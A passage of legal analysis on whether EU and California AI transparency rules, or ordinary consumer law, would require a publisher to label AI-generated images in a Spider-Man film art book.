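A fan could still cite the Commission's statement that authenticity includes whether content is what it purports to be in its "source or creation process". Someone who buys a book of film art may reasonably believe that people made the pictures, so an AI picture could seem inauthentic in that sense. But the Commission's examples concern things like whether a real person took part in an event, and a court would have to stretch them to cover how an artist painted a street.

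Even if the fan won that argument, the act has a lighter rule for deep fakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative or fictional. Whoever used the AI must still disclose them, but in a way that does not spoil the work. A line in the book's picture credits would probably be enough. The duty might fall on the artist or an outside studio rather than the publisher. The act also applies to American companies whose AI output reaches people in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

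California's law is even further from requiring a label on a book. It took effect on the same day, August 2, and originally applied only to providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. An amendment signed on September 30 removed that threshold immediately, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). Where technically feasible, providers must now embed a hidden record of which system made or altered an image and when, and offer a free tool for reading it. Artists and publishers who only use the software do not have these duties.

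TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that the California law excludes services that provide only films, television, streaming or games made by someone other than their users. The exclusion doesn't mention books, but a publisher hardly needs it, because printing a picture doesn't make a company the provider of an image generator. Providers who break the law face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, counted daily. Only public authorities can sue, so a buyer could not bring a case.

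California's rules may matter more for concept art online. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must detect these records and show users what they contain, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). If a design studio posts an AI-assisted sketch with the record intact, viewers may be able to see that AI was used without having to ask. But the record could easily be lost if the artist paints over the sketch and exports a flat copy.

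A disappointed buyer would have a better case under ordinary consumer law, which forbids sellers from misleading customers. If a publisher knowingly and falsely advertised a book as entirely the work of human artists, the buyer could complain in the United States, Britain or the EU without any special law on AI. None of the reports on the Spider-Man book quotes such a promise from Marvel. The buyer would also have to prove that AI had made the picture, which is hard to do from a printed page.
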